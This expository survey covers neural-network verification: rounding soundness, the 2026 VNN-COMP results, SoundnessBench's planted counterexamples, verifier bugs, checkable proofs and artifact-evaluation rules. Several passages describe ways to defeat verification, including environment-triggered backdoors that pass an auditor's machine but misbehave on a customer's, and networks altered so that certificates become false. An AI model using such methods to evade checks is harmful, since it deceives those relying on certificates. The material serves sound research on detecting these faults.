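A verifier can keep its own rounding errors from invalidating its proofs by calculating two numbers at each step, a lower bound rounded down and an upper bound rounded up. The exact result must lie between them. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, works this way. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes this as soundness "with respect to the real arithmetic", which is theoretical soundness. This mode runs only on CPUs, and users can turn it off for speed.

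The team's competition entries describe the guarantee less precisely. The team claims "floating-point soundness" without restriction in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, but limits the claim to CPUs in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues. PyRAT ran in 2026 on a machine with both a CPU and a GPU, and the team says the tool uses fast GPU computation for larger ReLU networks. The published results do not show how many of PyRAT's 1,586 proofs came from the sound mode.

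Outward rounding can also cover the running program, but only under strict conditions. If the program and the verifier perform the same operations in the same order and with the same precision, every value in the program stays inside the verifier's interval, because a result rounded to the nearest number always lies between the results rounded down and up. In the 32-bit example, a verifier that adds first gets an interval from 100,000,000 to 100,000,008. The subtraction then gives an interval from 0 to 8, which contains both possible answers.

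A verifier gets an interval containing only 1 if it subtracts first, or if it uses 64-bit numbers in either order. That interval is correct for the exact function, but it excludes the 0 that a 32-bit program produces when it adds first. A verifier that is sound in real arithmetic can therefore be unsound for the program as it runs, and using more precision in the verifier can hide the difference.

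Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes how Szász and colleagues exploited this gap. They planted backdoors triggered by the execution environment, such as the order of summation or the arithmetic precision, instead of by a pattern in the input. For example, an attacker could use the unit that calculates c above to build a network that answers normally when c is 1 and swaps its classes when c is 0. The network would pass every test on an auditor's machine that subtracts first but fail on a customer's machine that adds first.

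A backdoor with an environmental trigger never activates in exact arithmetic, so a more careful proof about the exact function would not expose it. By contrast, a theoretically sound verifier could never certify Zombori and colleagues' backdoored classifier. To rule out environmental triggers, a verifier has to cover every order of operations and every precision that the deployed program might use. Zombori and colleagues note that one parallel sum can have exponentially many possible orders.

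### How much ordinary certificates are affected

One reply to these attacks is that they need a malicious network or an input chosen to lie at the edge of a proof, and Murray's experiments largely support this. He tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates in exact fractions and has been formally verified, so only rounding when the network runs could make its certificates fail.

The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. It certifies an image at a Euclidean radius ε if

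margin at the image > L·ε.

Murray found counterexamples to the certificates for networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing images (Fashion MNIST) and CIFAR-10, even though L is usually larger than necessary, which should leave some slack to absorb rounding. With 32-bit arithmetic, the counterexamples occurred at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search from every certified test image found no ordinary 8-bit image that broke a certificate.

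Murray then altered the networks by adding a large constant (one million for the digit classifier) to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the function hardly changed, and accuracy on digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 digit images, but 24 of these certificates were now false at a radius of 0.3. With somewhat larger constants, the search refuted 204 certificates for clothing images and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates. The true counts may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

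Rounding therefore seems unlikely to change published certified accuracies much when a network is trained honestly and checked on ordinary images. Someone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network cannot rely on this. A system that accepts arbitrary inputs cannot either, because Jia and Rinard fooled a verifier on a normally trained network just by darkening images.

A developer might try to allow for rounding errors by verifying a network at a radius of 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard point out that this margin gives no guarantee, because an attacker who controls the network can enlarge the errors. The running network is also not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Increasing the Lipschitz constant L therefore cannot cover every case.

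### The cost of accounting for rounding

Murray's solution is to add a separate bound E on how much rounding can reduce the margin anywhere in the ball:

margin at the image > L·ε + E.

The new certifier rejected every certificate that his searches had refuted, and certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii. It can also run a network with 64-bit numbers before deployment and use the measurements to obtain a smaller E. Murray compared it with ERAN, a verifier that includes DeepPoly and can account for the network's rounding. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, here with 62 classes.

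| Dataset | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | ERAN, exact | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |

ERAN checks a smaller set of changes than Murray's certifier, so its guarantee is weaker even where it certifies a higher percentage. Its 32-bit analysis certifies almost nothing on three of the four datasets because its rounding allowances accumulate from layer to layer. Murray's adapted version of ERAN makes much smaller allowances but still certified only 3% on CIFAR-10.

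Without measurements, his own method also loses more than half of its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the radius, and larger inputs allow larger rounding errors. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses less than one percentage point. Neither tool lost any certificates to practical soundness with 64-bit numbers, but neither could certify anything with 16-bit numbers.

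The new guarantee still depends on the machine following standard rounding rules. TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, breaks one of these rules by replacing very small 32-bit numbers with zero. Murray extended the theory to this case, but the proof assistant that checked the rest of the theory has not checked the extension. The program that issues the certificates is also a separate implementation, with no formal proof of correctness.

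### Quantised networks and program verifiers

If a network's weights and the values passed between its layers are restricted to coarse steps, a program can remove rounding errors completely. For example, if they are all multiples of 1/16, every product and every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the total rounding error stays below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 restores the exact result on any machine. Jia and Rinard propose such quantisation to make the verifier's results match those of the running network. In binarised networks, an extreme form of quantisation, complete verification can be sound in practice too.

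This requires a different network. A developer who quantises an existing one has to verify it again, because small changes to the weights can change its answers. A programmer must also implement the rounding step exactly as specified. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that there was much less research on training and verifying quantised networks than ordinary ones.

The most direct approach is to verify the program code with its rounded arithmetic, but the results of Manino and colleagues show how difficult this is. With no special model of mathematical functions, the software verifier ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones on their 912 problems, while CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. The largest network in the benchmark has about 170,000 parameters, far fewer than most image classifiers in the competition.

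Most leading neural-network verifiers still assume exact arithmetic. Murray reports that α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV assume it both for the network and for their own calculations. These tools come from both the formal-methods and machine-learning communities. Formal-methods researchers define soundness more strictly, but many of their own tools meet that definition only if one ignores rounding.

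### Checking counterexamples in the 2026 competition

Rounding also affects refutations. A tool may calculate that an input narrowly violates a property, while another program running the same network finds that the property just holds. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that violated the specification's limits by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changed the problem the tools had to solve.

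Suppose a network returns its input x unchanged, x must lie between 0 and 1, and a counterexample needs an output of at least 1.00005. No permitted input produces such an output, so a tool that answers UNSAT is correct. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, another tool could submit x = 1.00005 and receive credit for a counterexample. Both answers would count as correct because the second tool solved a problem with a slightly larger input range.

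In 2026, the organisers required the input in a submitted counterexample to meet the input limits exactly. They ran the network on that input on a CPU, using fixed versions of Python and ONNX Runtime, which executes neural networks. If the output also met its conditions exactly, the counterexample was correct and could be used to penalise tools that had answered UNSAT. If the output missed the conditions by at most 0.0001, the organisers put the result in a separate class, which earned full points but could not make another tool's UNSAT answer wrong.

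Under these rules, x = 1.00005 is no longer acceptable. But a tool could submit x = 1, whose output misses the required value by only 0.00005, and earn full points, while the tool that returned UNSAT would keep its points too. Contradictory answers can still both earn points, although the organisers no longer treat the near miss as proof that a counterexample exists.

The new rules make borderline decisions reproducible, but ONNX Runtime also rounds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that its output may differ from the exact result that many verifiers reason about. A tool that correctly proves a property in exact arithmetic could lose 150 points if rounding in ONNX Runtime pushes an output just over the limit. A counterexample that passes the check on a CPU may also fail on the GPU that runs the deployed network.

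## Errors in verifiers and the means of catching them

Rounding errors and ordinary programming mistakes can both make a verifier report a false proof. A soundness theorem covers the algorithm but not the code that implements it, which often relies on a shared library and an external solver. Running the network on a reported counterexample shows whether it is correct, but a false proof can go unnoticed until someone finds a real counterexample.

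### A perfect score in 2023

At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou, a verifier from the group behind Reluplex, marked every instance of the vision-transformer benchmark as verified. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

No rival tool could have exposed the error during the competition. Only a valid counterexample can overturn an UNSAT answer, a rule that also appears in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which attacks could find counterexamples, and no entrant found one for the remaining images, so a program that always answered UNSAT without analyzing the network would have done as well as Marabou.

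The 2026 competition used the benchmark again, and ACT was the only tool to prove every instance. Ladner and colleagues reproduce a warning from the α,β-CROWN team that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may be better at transformers, but the published results cannot rule out a repeat of 2023.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues responded by building networks with counterexamples they knew in advance. One member of the group, Huan Zhang, co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, so they were also testing their own tool.

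For each network, they drew 20 random input points with 10, 25 or 75 values each and gave every point a random label. For ten of the points, they planted a counterexample by choosing a second point near a corner of the perturbation ball, with every value changed by 98% to 100% of ε, and assigning it the wrong label. The other ten had no planted counterexample, so developers could not assume that every property was false.

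The training loss had two conflicting parts. One part pushed the network to misclassify the planted points. The other was adversarial training, which pushed it to classify correctly every input that an attack could find. Two adjustments made this work:

- An ordinary loss keeps increasing the wrong class's lead at the planted point, which makes the point easier to find. Zhou and colleagues stopped pushing once the lead reached 0.01.
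- Training against the latest attack often undid the network's resistance to earlier ones. They therefore trained on the results of attacks from the last 300 passes through the data.

In a test on four settings, using both adjustments kept an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten planted counterexamples hidden. Without the limit on the lead, the average was at most 1.2. Keeping only the last ten attacks left none hidden.

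After training, they ran PGD with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They discarded every planted counterexample that either one found, which left 206 of the original 260, spread across 25 of the 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from an input that the network classified correctly, although the perturbation radii were 0.5 and 0.2.

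### What the planted counterexamples exposed

Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per instance. Any proof for an instance with a planted counterexample had to be false, and the table lists every such proof.

| Verifier | Networks | Planted counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | two with average pooling | 10 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | two with average pooling | 10 | 7 |
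| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | two with average pooling | 10 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | two with average pooling | 10 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | two vision transformers | 20 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | one with a smooth activation function, tanh | 10 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the transformers.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that both used to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the average of the values inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so that successive windows never overlapped. For a window three pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time, it therefore computed bounds for a different network, without warning. The library's developers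 fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

Agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence that a result is correct if the verifiers share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT come from different communities and search for proofs in different ways, but one wrong assumption in a shared library caused errors in both.

Marabou's developers suspected a bug in how it interacts with the quadratic-programming engine of the commercial optimiser Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown. The 2023 version also reported proofs for all 20 transformer instances that had no planted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of them.

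A verifier can pass SoundnessBench and still have a serious bug. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input region and the bounds on each layer. On the four networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only when they had shrunk these by 26% to 50%. Shrinking the input region by just over 2% is enough to exclude every planted counterexample, but the verifiers' bounds were still too loose, or their search too slow, to produce a proof. When the researchers instead made the tools discard random branches of the search, no false proof appeared until the tools were discarding at least 38% of them.

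ACT has a more direct test that needs no counterexample to the final property. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the values in each layer lie within the bounds the verifier calculated. If a neuron's upper bound is 2 and a sample produces 2.1, the bound is wrong, even if the network's answer is correct. This test can also miss errors, since all the sampled values may fall within a wrong bound. Once a bug is found, Elsaleh and Katz's DelBugV (2023) shrinks the network that triggers it, which makes the cause easier to locate.

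### Logic formulas with known answers

The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed to the competition, has known answers because its networks encode logical formulas. Manino generated 100 random 3SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. He turned each formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, using the kind of encoding found in proofs that verification is NP-hard. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

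A formula with two variables shows what the benchmark tests. No choice of true and false satisfies all four of the conditions "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q". The units that detect a broken condition are

ReLU(1 − p − q), ReLU(q − p), ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(p + q − 1).

If p and q are both 0.5, all four units output 0, as if every condition held. The network therefore has a second output, which sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over the inputs and must not exceed 0. At this point it is 1, so the point is not a counterexample and the correct answer is UNSAT. A verifier that mishandled the second output could report a false counterexample, so the benchmark can expose this error as well as false proofs.

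In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties, possibly because its attack stops close to a corner instead of exactly on it. An input of 0.999 instead of 1 leaves the second output at 0.001, ten times the organisers' tolerance.

The benchmark's networks have no convolution or pooling layers, so it could not have revealed the bug in auto_LiRPA. NeuralSAT also received 94 penalties on other benchmarks despite its perfect result on this one.

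### The penalised answers of 2026

Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 answers in the regular track that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661), 16 others (294) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), malware (2), ACAS Xu (1), control certificates (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
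| ACT | 10 | distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These numbers do not measure false proofs, because a tool receives the same penalty for answering UNSAT when a counterexample exists and for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. Only the first error would lead someone to trust an unsafe network.

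Agate accounts for 84% of the total, and most of its penalties were for invalid counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid. The results fit this account, since the organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182.

The totals for each benchmark show that some of Agate's penalties were for properties that α,β-CROWN proved. If those proofs are correct, the right answer was UNSAT, so these penalties must be for unsupported reports of violations. On a benchmark about computer systems, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties and Agate received one penalty. On the image-generation benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and Agate received 18 penalties, so at least five were for proved properties. By the same reasoning, at least eight of Agate's 15 penalties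 on a power-grid benchmark were for proved properties. Agate therefore reported at least 14 violations that do not exist, if the proofs are correct, and the bug that Shriver describes cannot have caused these reports by corrupting real counterexamples.

The same method partly explains ACT's three penalties on ACAS Xu. ACT correctly settled all but one of the 47 instances with counterexamples, so at least two of the penalties were for reporting violations of properties that hold. For NeuralSAT and nnenum, the totals do not distinguish false violations from false proofs. α,β-CROWN's single penalty also remains unexplained.

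Penalties affected the tools' scores very differently. On safeNLP, nnenum earned 8,410 points for 841 correct answers and lost 8,100 for 54 incorrect ones. NeuralSAT had 963 correct answers there, but its 86 penalties reduced its benchmark score to zero. Without them it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and finished third overall, about one point ahead of PyRAT. The organisers count a negative total as zero, so further penalties don't lower a score that has already reached zero. Agate's total of −97,530 points on safeNLP therefore counted as zero in the ranking, as a total of −10 would have.

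Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no penalties, but this means only that no other tool refuted their answers. SobolBox received credit for nine UNSAT answers on the image-generation benchmark, one more than any other tool, although its sampling method cannot prove that a property holds.

The organisers judge answers by the counterexamples that tools find, even when a benchmark's correct answers are known. They plan to explore using those known answers directly in later competitions.

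### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also supply a proof with each UNSAT answer for a separate, much simpler program to check. The user no longer has to trust the verifier, because the checker rejects any faulty proof that a bug produces. Solvers for logic problems already work this way. Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz brought the idea to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

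Marabou's proofs take the form of a tree that follows its case splits. Consider again the network with the margin 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1. With a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), a counterexample needs a + b ≥ 1.5. The proof splits the problem at x = 0:

- If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b = 0, so a + b = x ≤ 1, which contradicts a + b ≥ 1.5.
- If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, so a + b = −x ≤ 1, which is again a contradiction.

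The checker confirms that the two cases cover every x, that the equations match the network and that each case ends in a contradiction. In larger problems, a proof can give a multiplier for each linear inequality. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results to get an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 0.5. Finding the splits and multipliers may take hours, but the checker only has to do the arithmetic. If a bug made the verifier skip the case x ≤ 0, the proof tree would be incomplete and the checker would reject it.

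*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of having verifiers produce proofs. The proofs tend to be large, which greatly increases the verifier's memory use, and the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The verifier also has to switch off any optimisation that the proof format does not support, which slows it down. Zhou and colleagues add that a proof mechanism built into one verifier cannot test other verifiers' answers.

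Elboher and colleagues propose making proofs smaller by proving the property for a simplified network. Their method, which combines Marabou with the tool CORA, removes neurons and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval. Suppose one neuron always outputs between 0.9 and 1, another outputs between 0.95 and 1.05, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Together they contribute between 0.75 and 1.05. The simplified network drops both neurons and allows any constant in that interval, so its possible outputs include all of the original network's.

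When a verifier works on a simplified version of a network, a complete proof has two parts. One shows that the simplified network satisfies the property, and the other shows that the simplified network covers every behaviour of the original. The verifier searches for a counterexample without recording a proof. If it finds one that works only in the simplified network, it restores some detail and tries again. It produces a proof only after it reaches UNSAT, meaning that no counterexample exists in the simplified network.

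Elboher and colleagues present this as work in progress and leave implementation and evaluation for later. They expect smaller networks to have smaller proofs, which is plausible, but the wider intervals could also require more splits.

Work on proof production now also appears at machine-learning conferences. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, from the group that developed NeuralSAT, published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* at NeurIPS 2025.

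### A certifier with verified code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved the correctness of the certifier that Murray later tested for rounding errors. The proof covers every answer the program gives, so users do not have to store or check a separate proof for each image. Such a proof is practical because the certifier only calculates the Lipschitz constant L and compares the margin with L·ε.

Even a program this simple can be wrong. Suppose a layer triples one input and leaves another unchanged, so it can make a change up to three times as long. Power iteration, a common way to calculate this factor, approaches it from below. If it starts with equal changes to both inputs, its first estimate is √5, or about 2.24. A certifier that stopped there and used this estimate as L would accept an image with a margin of 2.5 at a radius of 1, but it would reject the image if it used the correct value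 of 3. Code like this can pass ordinary tests, but a formal proof would fail at the step that requires L to be an upper limit.

Because the certifier is so simple, it cannot prove robustness when the inequality fails, and it does not search for counterexamples. A tool such as α,β-CROWN would be much harder to verify in the same way because it uses search, GPU calculations and an external solver.

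In the regular track of the 2026 competition, the organisers accepted 13,202 UNSAT answers, counting each tool separately, without requiring a proof for any of them. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. If proofs were mandatory, ACT would have to show how it proved all 200 transformer instances, and SobolBox could no longer earn points for UNSAT answers based on sampling.

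## Artifact evaluation and code-release rules

When a paper has no proofs to check, a sceptical reader can still run its software. At CAV and TACAS, a separate committee does this for readers in a review called artifact evaluation. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which rely mainly on disclosure, authors describe their experiments and often release their code, and each reviewer decides whether to look at it.

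### What the committees at CAV and TACAS run

Software engineers pioneered artifact evaluation at the FSE conference in 2011, according to *Artifact Evaluations for Stronger Research Results* (Beyer and Winter, 2025). CAV followed in 2015, when its organisers invited researchers with accepted papers to take part and promised at least three reviewers per artifact (*Artifact Evaluation*, CAV 2015). TACAS had a voluntary scheme by 2018 and made it compulsory in 2019 for papers that present a tool. CAV had done the same by 2020.

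For a verifier, an artifact typically contains the program, the networks and properties from the experiments, the settings, a licence, and instructions for repeating each result. Authors usually pack it as a virtual machine or a Docker container, both of which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. Under CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* rules for 2026, the review had three steps:

1. In a smoke test lasting six days, at least two committee members installed the artifact and ran a short trial, without checking any claims.
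2. The authors had five days to repair technical faults.
3. Over the next 16 days, the reviewers ran the experiments and compared the results with the claims in the paper.

The organisers wanted instructions that any computer science graduate could follow. If the full experiments take days or weeks, authors should offer a representative part that runs in about eight hours on a laptop.

Both conferences award three badges. "Available" means the artifact is in a permanent public archive such as Zenodo, under an identifier that always leads to the same version. A GitHub page is not enough, because its owner can change or delete it. TACAS awards "Functional" to an artifact that works as described and reproduces all or almost all of the paper's key results. "Reusable" also requires good documentation and a design that others can adapt.

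None of these badges means that an independent team has confirmed the findings. TACAS lists separate badges for that, in a guide to good practice based on the standards of the ACM, a computing society. "Reproduced" means that other researchers obtained the results with the original artifact, and "Replicated" means that they obtained them without it. A verifier with a wrong bound can produce every number in its paper and earn the Functional badge, but a replication with a verifier written from scratch might give different results.

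CAV came closer to asking about soundness in 2025. Under that year's *Artifact Evaluation* rules, reviewers considering the Functional badge had to ask whether the authors had documented how they tested their tool's correctness, for example by comparing it with other tools. Reviewers did not have to design a test themselves. The 2026 criteria do not include the question about correctness testing.

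### Which papers must take part

CAV made artifact evaluation optional for every type of paper in 2026, but its *Call for Papers* for 2027 makes it mandatory again for tool papers. TACAS did not change its rules between 2025 and 2026, and it keeps evaluation mandatory for tool papers in 2027.

| Conference | Who must submit an artifact | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| CAV 2025 | Authors of tool papers | A tool paper needs a Functional artifact |
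| CAV 2026 | Nobody | None |
| CAV 2027 | Authors of tool papers | A tool paper must pass both reviews |
| TACAS 2025 and 2026 | Authors of tool papers and tool demonstrations | Paper reviewers take the result into account |

A paper that introduces a new bound or training method would normally count as a research paper. At both conferences, submitting an artifact with a research paper is optional, and the committee examines any artifact only after the paper is accepted. The strictest rules therefore apply to papers that describe software, even though the underlying method may have been published elsewhere without an artifact check.

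The TACAS chairs may exempt even tool papers from parts of the evaluation because of special hardware such as GPUs, extreme computing needs or licensing problems. The chairs describe these circumstances as exceptional, but they are normal for neural-network verifiers. Of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, ten ran on a machine with a GPU, and four list the commercial products Gurobi or MATLAB as requirements. CAV suggests free substitutes, such as GNU Octave for MATLAB, but warns that the results may then differ too much from the paper's for a Functional badge.

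### Checklists and code at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

NeurIPS began its reproducibility programme in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes its three parts: a checklist, a policy on code and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers.

The organisers had tried out the checklist on the final versions of the 2018 papers. In 2019, every author had to complete it on submission and again after acceptance. It covered matters such as the ranges of hyperparameters tried, the division of data into training and test sets, and error bars. Researchers marked error bars as not applicable to their results in 36% of submissions.

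NeurIPS expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that introduced and tested a new algorithm, and it did not expect reviewers to use the code to judge whether the work was sound. The share of accepted papers with code still rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. ICML, which told authors that code availability would count in the decision, reached 67% in 2019. ICML adapted the checklist in 2020. ICLR had hosted the first reproducibility challenge in 2018. Because ICLR submissions are public during review, students could reimplement them as course projects and question the authors online.

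Reviewers often did not look at code even when it was available. In the 2019 NeurIPS survey, they reported that code was available in 5,298 cases. They had looked at it in 2,255 of these (43%) and found it useful in 1,315. About a third of reviewers found the checklist useful for evaluating the paper. About 40% of submissions were marked on the checklist as having supplied code from the start, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of them. Some authors may have answered wrongly, or some reviewers may have overlooked the code.

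The rules have remained similar. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS requires the checklist, encourages authors to upload code, and tells reviewers that a "no" to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper. Reviewers do not have to read supplementary material. Under its code guidelines, NeurIPS accepts that submitted code may not run by itself if it needs special hardware or a paid mathematical solver. TACAS grants exemptions for much the same obstacles.

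NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, now called Evaluations & Datasets. Authors cannot submit the same paper to both this track and the main one. For new datasets in the main track, NeurIPS recommends a permanent repository, a persistent identifier, a standard machine-readable description and a clear licence, and it asks authors to justify any omission.

In 2026, the reproducibility challenge became an official NeurIPS track. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* allows studies that confirm a published claim, confirm it in part or fail to reproduce it, but the journal TMLR must accept them first. Such a study is a more demanding check than a committee's rerun, but it takes place after the original paper is published and only if someone chooses to investigate that paper.

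The size of NeurIPS may help explain why it does not evaluate every artifact. Beyer and Winter recommend three reviewers per artifact and three artifacts per reviewer, so a committee needs about as many members as there are artifacts. TACAS listed 84 committee members in 2026. NeurIPS accepted about 1,400 papers in 2019, and many of their experiments would have needed GPUs.

### One robustness paper in both systems

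Suppose a team trains a CIFAR-10 classifier, writes a new verifier for it and reports a certified accuracy of 66% at a radius of 2/255, two points above the best earlier method. The team could submit the work to TACAS 2026 as a tool paper or to the NeurIPS 2026 main track. The table shows how likely each conference is to catch five possible faults.

| Fault | TACAS tool paper | NeurIPS main track |
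|---|---|---|
| The code is missing | Certain, unless the chairs grant an exemption | Likely, but the paper could still be accepted |
| The numbers do not reproduce | Likely if the gap is large | Only if a reviewer runs the code |
| The baseline is under-tuned | Possible, through the paper's reviewers | Possible, with help from the checklist |
| A bound is unsound | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Rounding invalidates some proofs | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

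Small errors in a reported certified accuracy could escape the TACAS committee because certification is slow. At the 47 seconds per image that α,β-CROWN needed for comparable networks, the whole test set would take about 130 hours. An eight-hour run would cover some 610 images, and a laptop without a powerful GPU would process fewer. An estimate from 610 random images has a margin of error of almost four percentage points, so the reviewers would probably not notice if the true figure were 64% instead of 66%.

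Reviewers could detect false results much better with a log of the result for every image. If the team had wrongly listed 200 of the 10,000 images as certified, about 12 of them would be among the 610 the reviewers reran, and the rerun would contradict the log on each one. In 2025, CAV asked for log files where possible. The log would also need running times, because a slower machine would time out on some images and reviewers would have to distinguish those timeouts from false entries.

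An under-tuned baseline is harder to detect by running code, because the artifact includes the poor settings and the script would reproduce the poor result exactly. The NeurIPS checklist could help, since a reviewer might see that a team tried 100 settings for its own method and one for the baseline. But researchers in this field published under-tuned baselines for years, including at conferences with such checklists.

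If a verifier mishandled pooling layers with overlapping windows, as the shared library auto_LiRPA once did, the committee would reproduce every false proof when it reran the code. Comparing the results with those of an independent verifier might reveal the error, if that verifier supports the same layer. A NeurIPS reviewer might check the theorem behind the bound and find it correct, since the mistake is in the code. Errors in the mathematics can also survive review, because neither conference requires reviewers to read the supplementary pages, where authors often put long proofs.

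Artifact evaluation is least likely to reveal rounding errors. Beyer and Winter recommend containers partly because they make a reviewer's results less likely to differ from the authors'. This helps with ordinary reproduction, but it also lets a proof pass if it fails only with another library or order of summation. To find such a fault, the committee would have to vary the environment and search for inputs close to the decision boundary, which neither conference asks for. A benchmark with planted counterexamples, such as SoundnessBench, would test for unsound bounds more directly.

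### Does artifact evaluation work?

The best evidence is on whether artifacts remain available. Beyer and Winter report figures from a 2022 study, which Winter led, of papers that link to artifacts. The table shows how many of the 2,364 links still worked.

| | With an Available badge | Without an Available badge |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated artifact | 675 of 676 (99.9%) | 431 of 473 (91.1%) |
| No evaluated artifact | 65 of 67 (97.0%) | 1,032 of 1,148 (89.9%) |

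Among papers without the Available badge, evaluation made a difference of only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. Permanent archiving seems to matter more than the committee's inspection for keeping artifacts available. Part of the badge's advantage may come from age, since conferences introduced it later and older links have had more time to break. The study also found no association between evaluated artifacts and higher citation counts.

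For a 2020 paper, Hermann, Winter and Siegmund surveyed people who had served on artifact evaluation committees and found no consensus on how good an artifact must be.

Pineau and colleagues found that machine learning submissions with code received higher scores from reviewers. This does not show that the code caused the higher scores, because careful researchers may both write better papers and release more code. Pineau and colleagues reported no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of published work.

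In a 2019 study, Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with 63.5%. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so the difference probably overstates the value of contact, but it still suggests that many failures came from missing details. Artifact evaluation helps because reviewers can report a crash or an unclear instruction while the authors are still available to fix it.

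These studies measure access, citations, reviewers' opinions and successful reproduction, but not how often a committee finds a wrong result, which a user of certified networks would most want to know.

### What the competition requires

VNN-COMP has stricter rules on running software than either kind of conference. Each team must supply a script that installs its tool and any licences without human help, and further scripts that prepare and run a single instance. The organisers then run every tool themselves on rented Amazon computers, as Ladner and colleagues describe. Teams choose among three machines of equal cost, two of which have GPUs, so the standard set-up includes the hardware that makes a verifier hard to evaluate at TACAS.

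The competition also avoids the problem of poorly tuned rivals, because each team chooses the settings for its own tool. Its report identifies submitted versions by "commit", a code for one exact state of a program's files, or by a link to a dedicated repository. The α,β-CROWN team keeps such a repository for its competition version and directs other users to the main one. The benchmarks and results are also public.

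In 2026, the organisers also published the evaluation platform. Teams can install it on their own servers, where it runs the benchmarks in a Docker container the same way it does on the Amazon machines. The organisers did this mainly to save money, because teams had been testing their entries at the organisers' expense. Outsiders can also use the platform to rerun the competition for any tool they can obtain.

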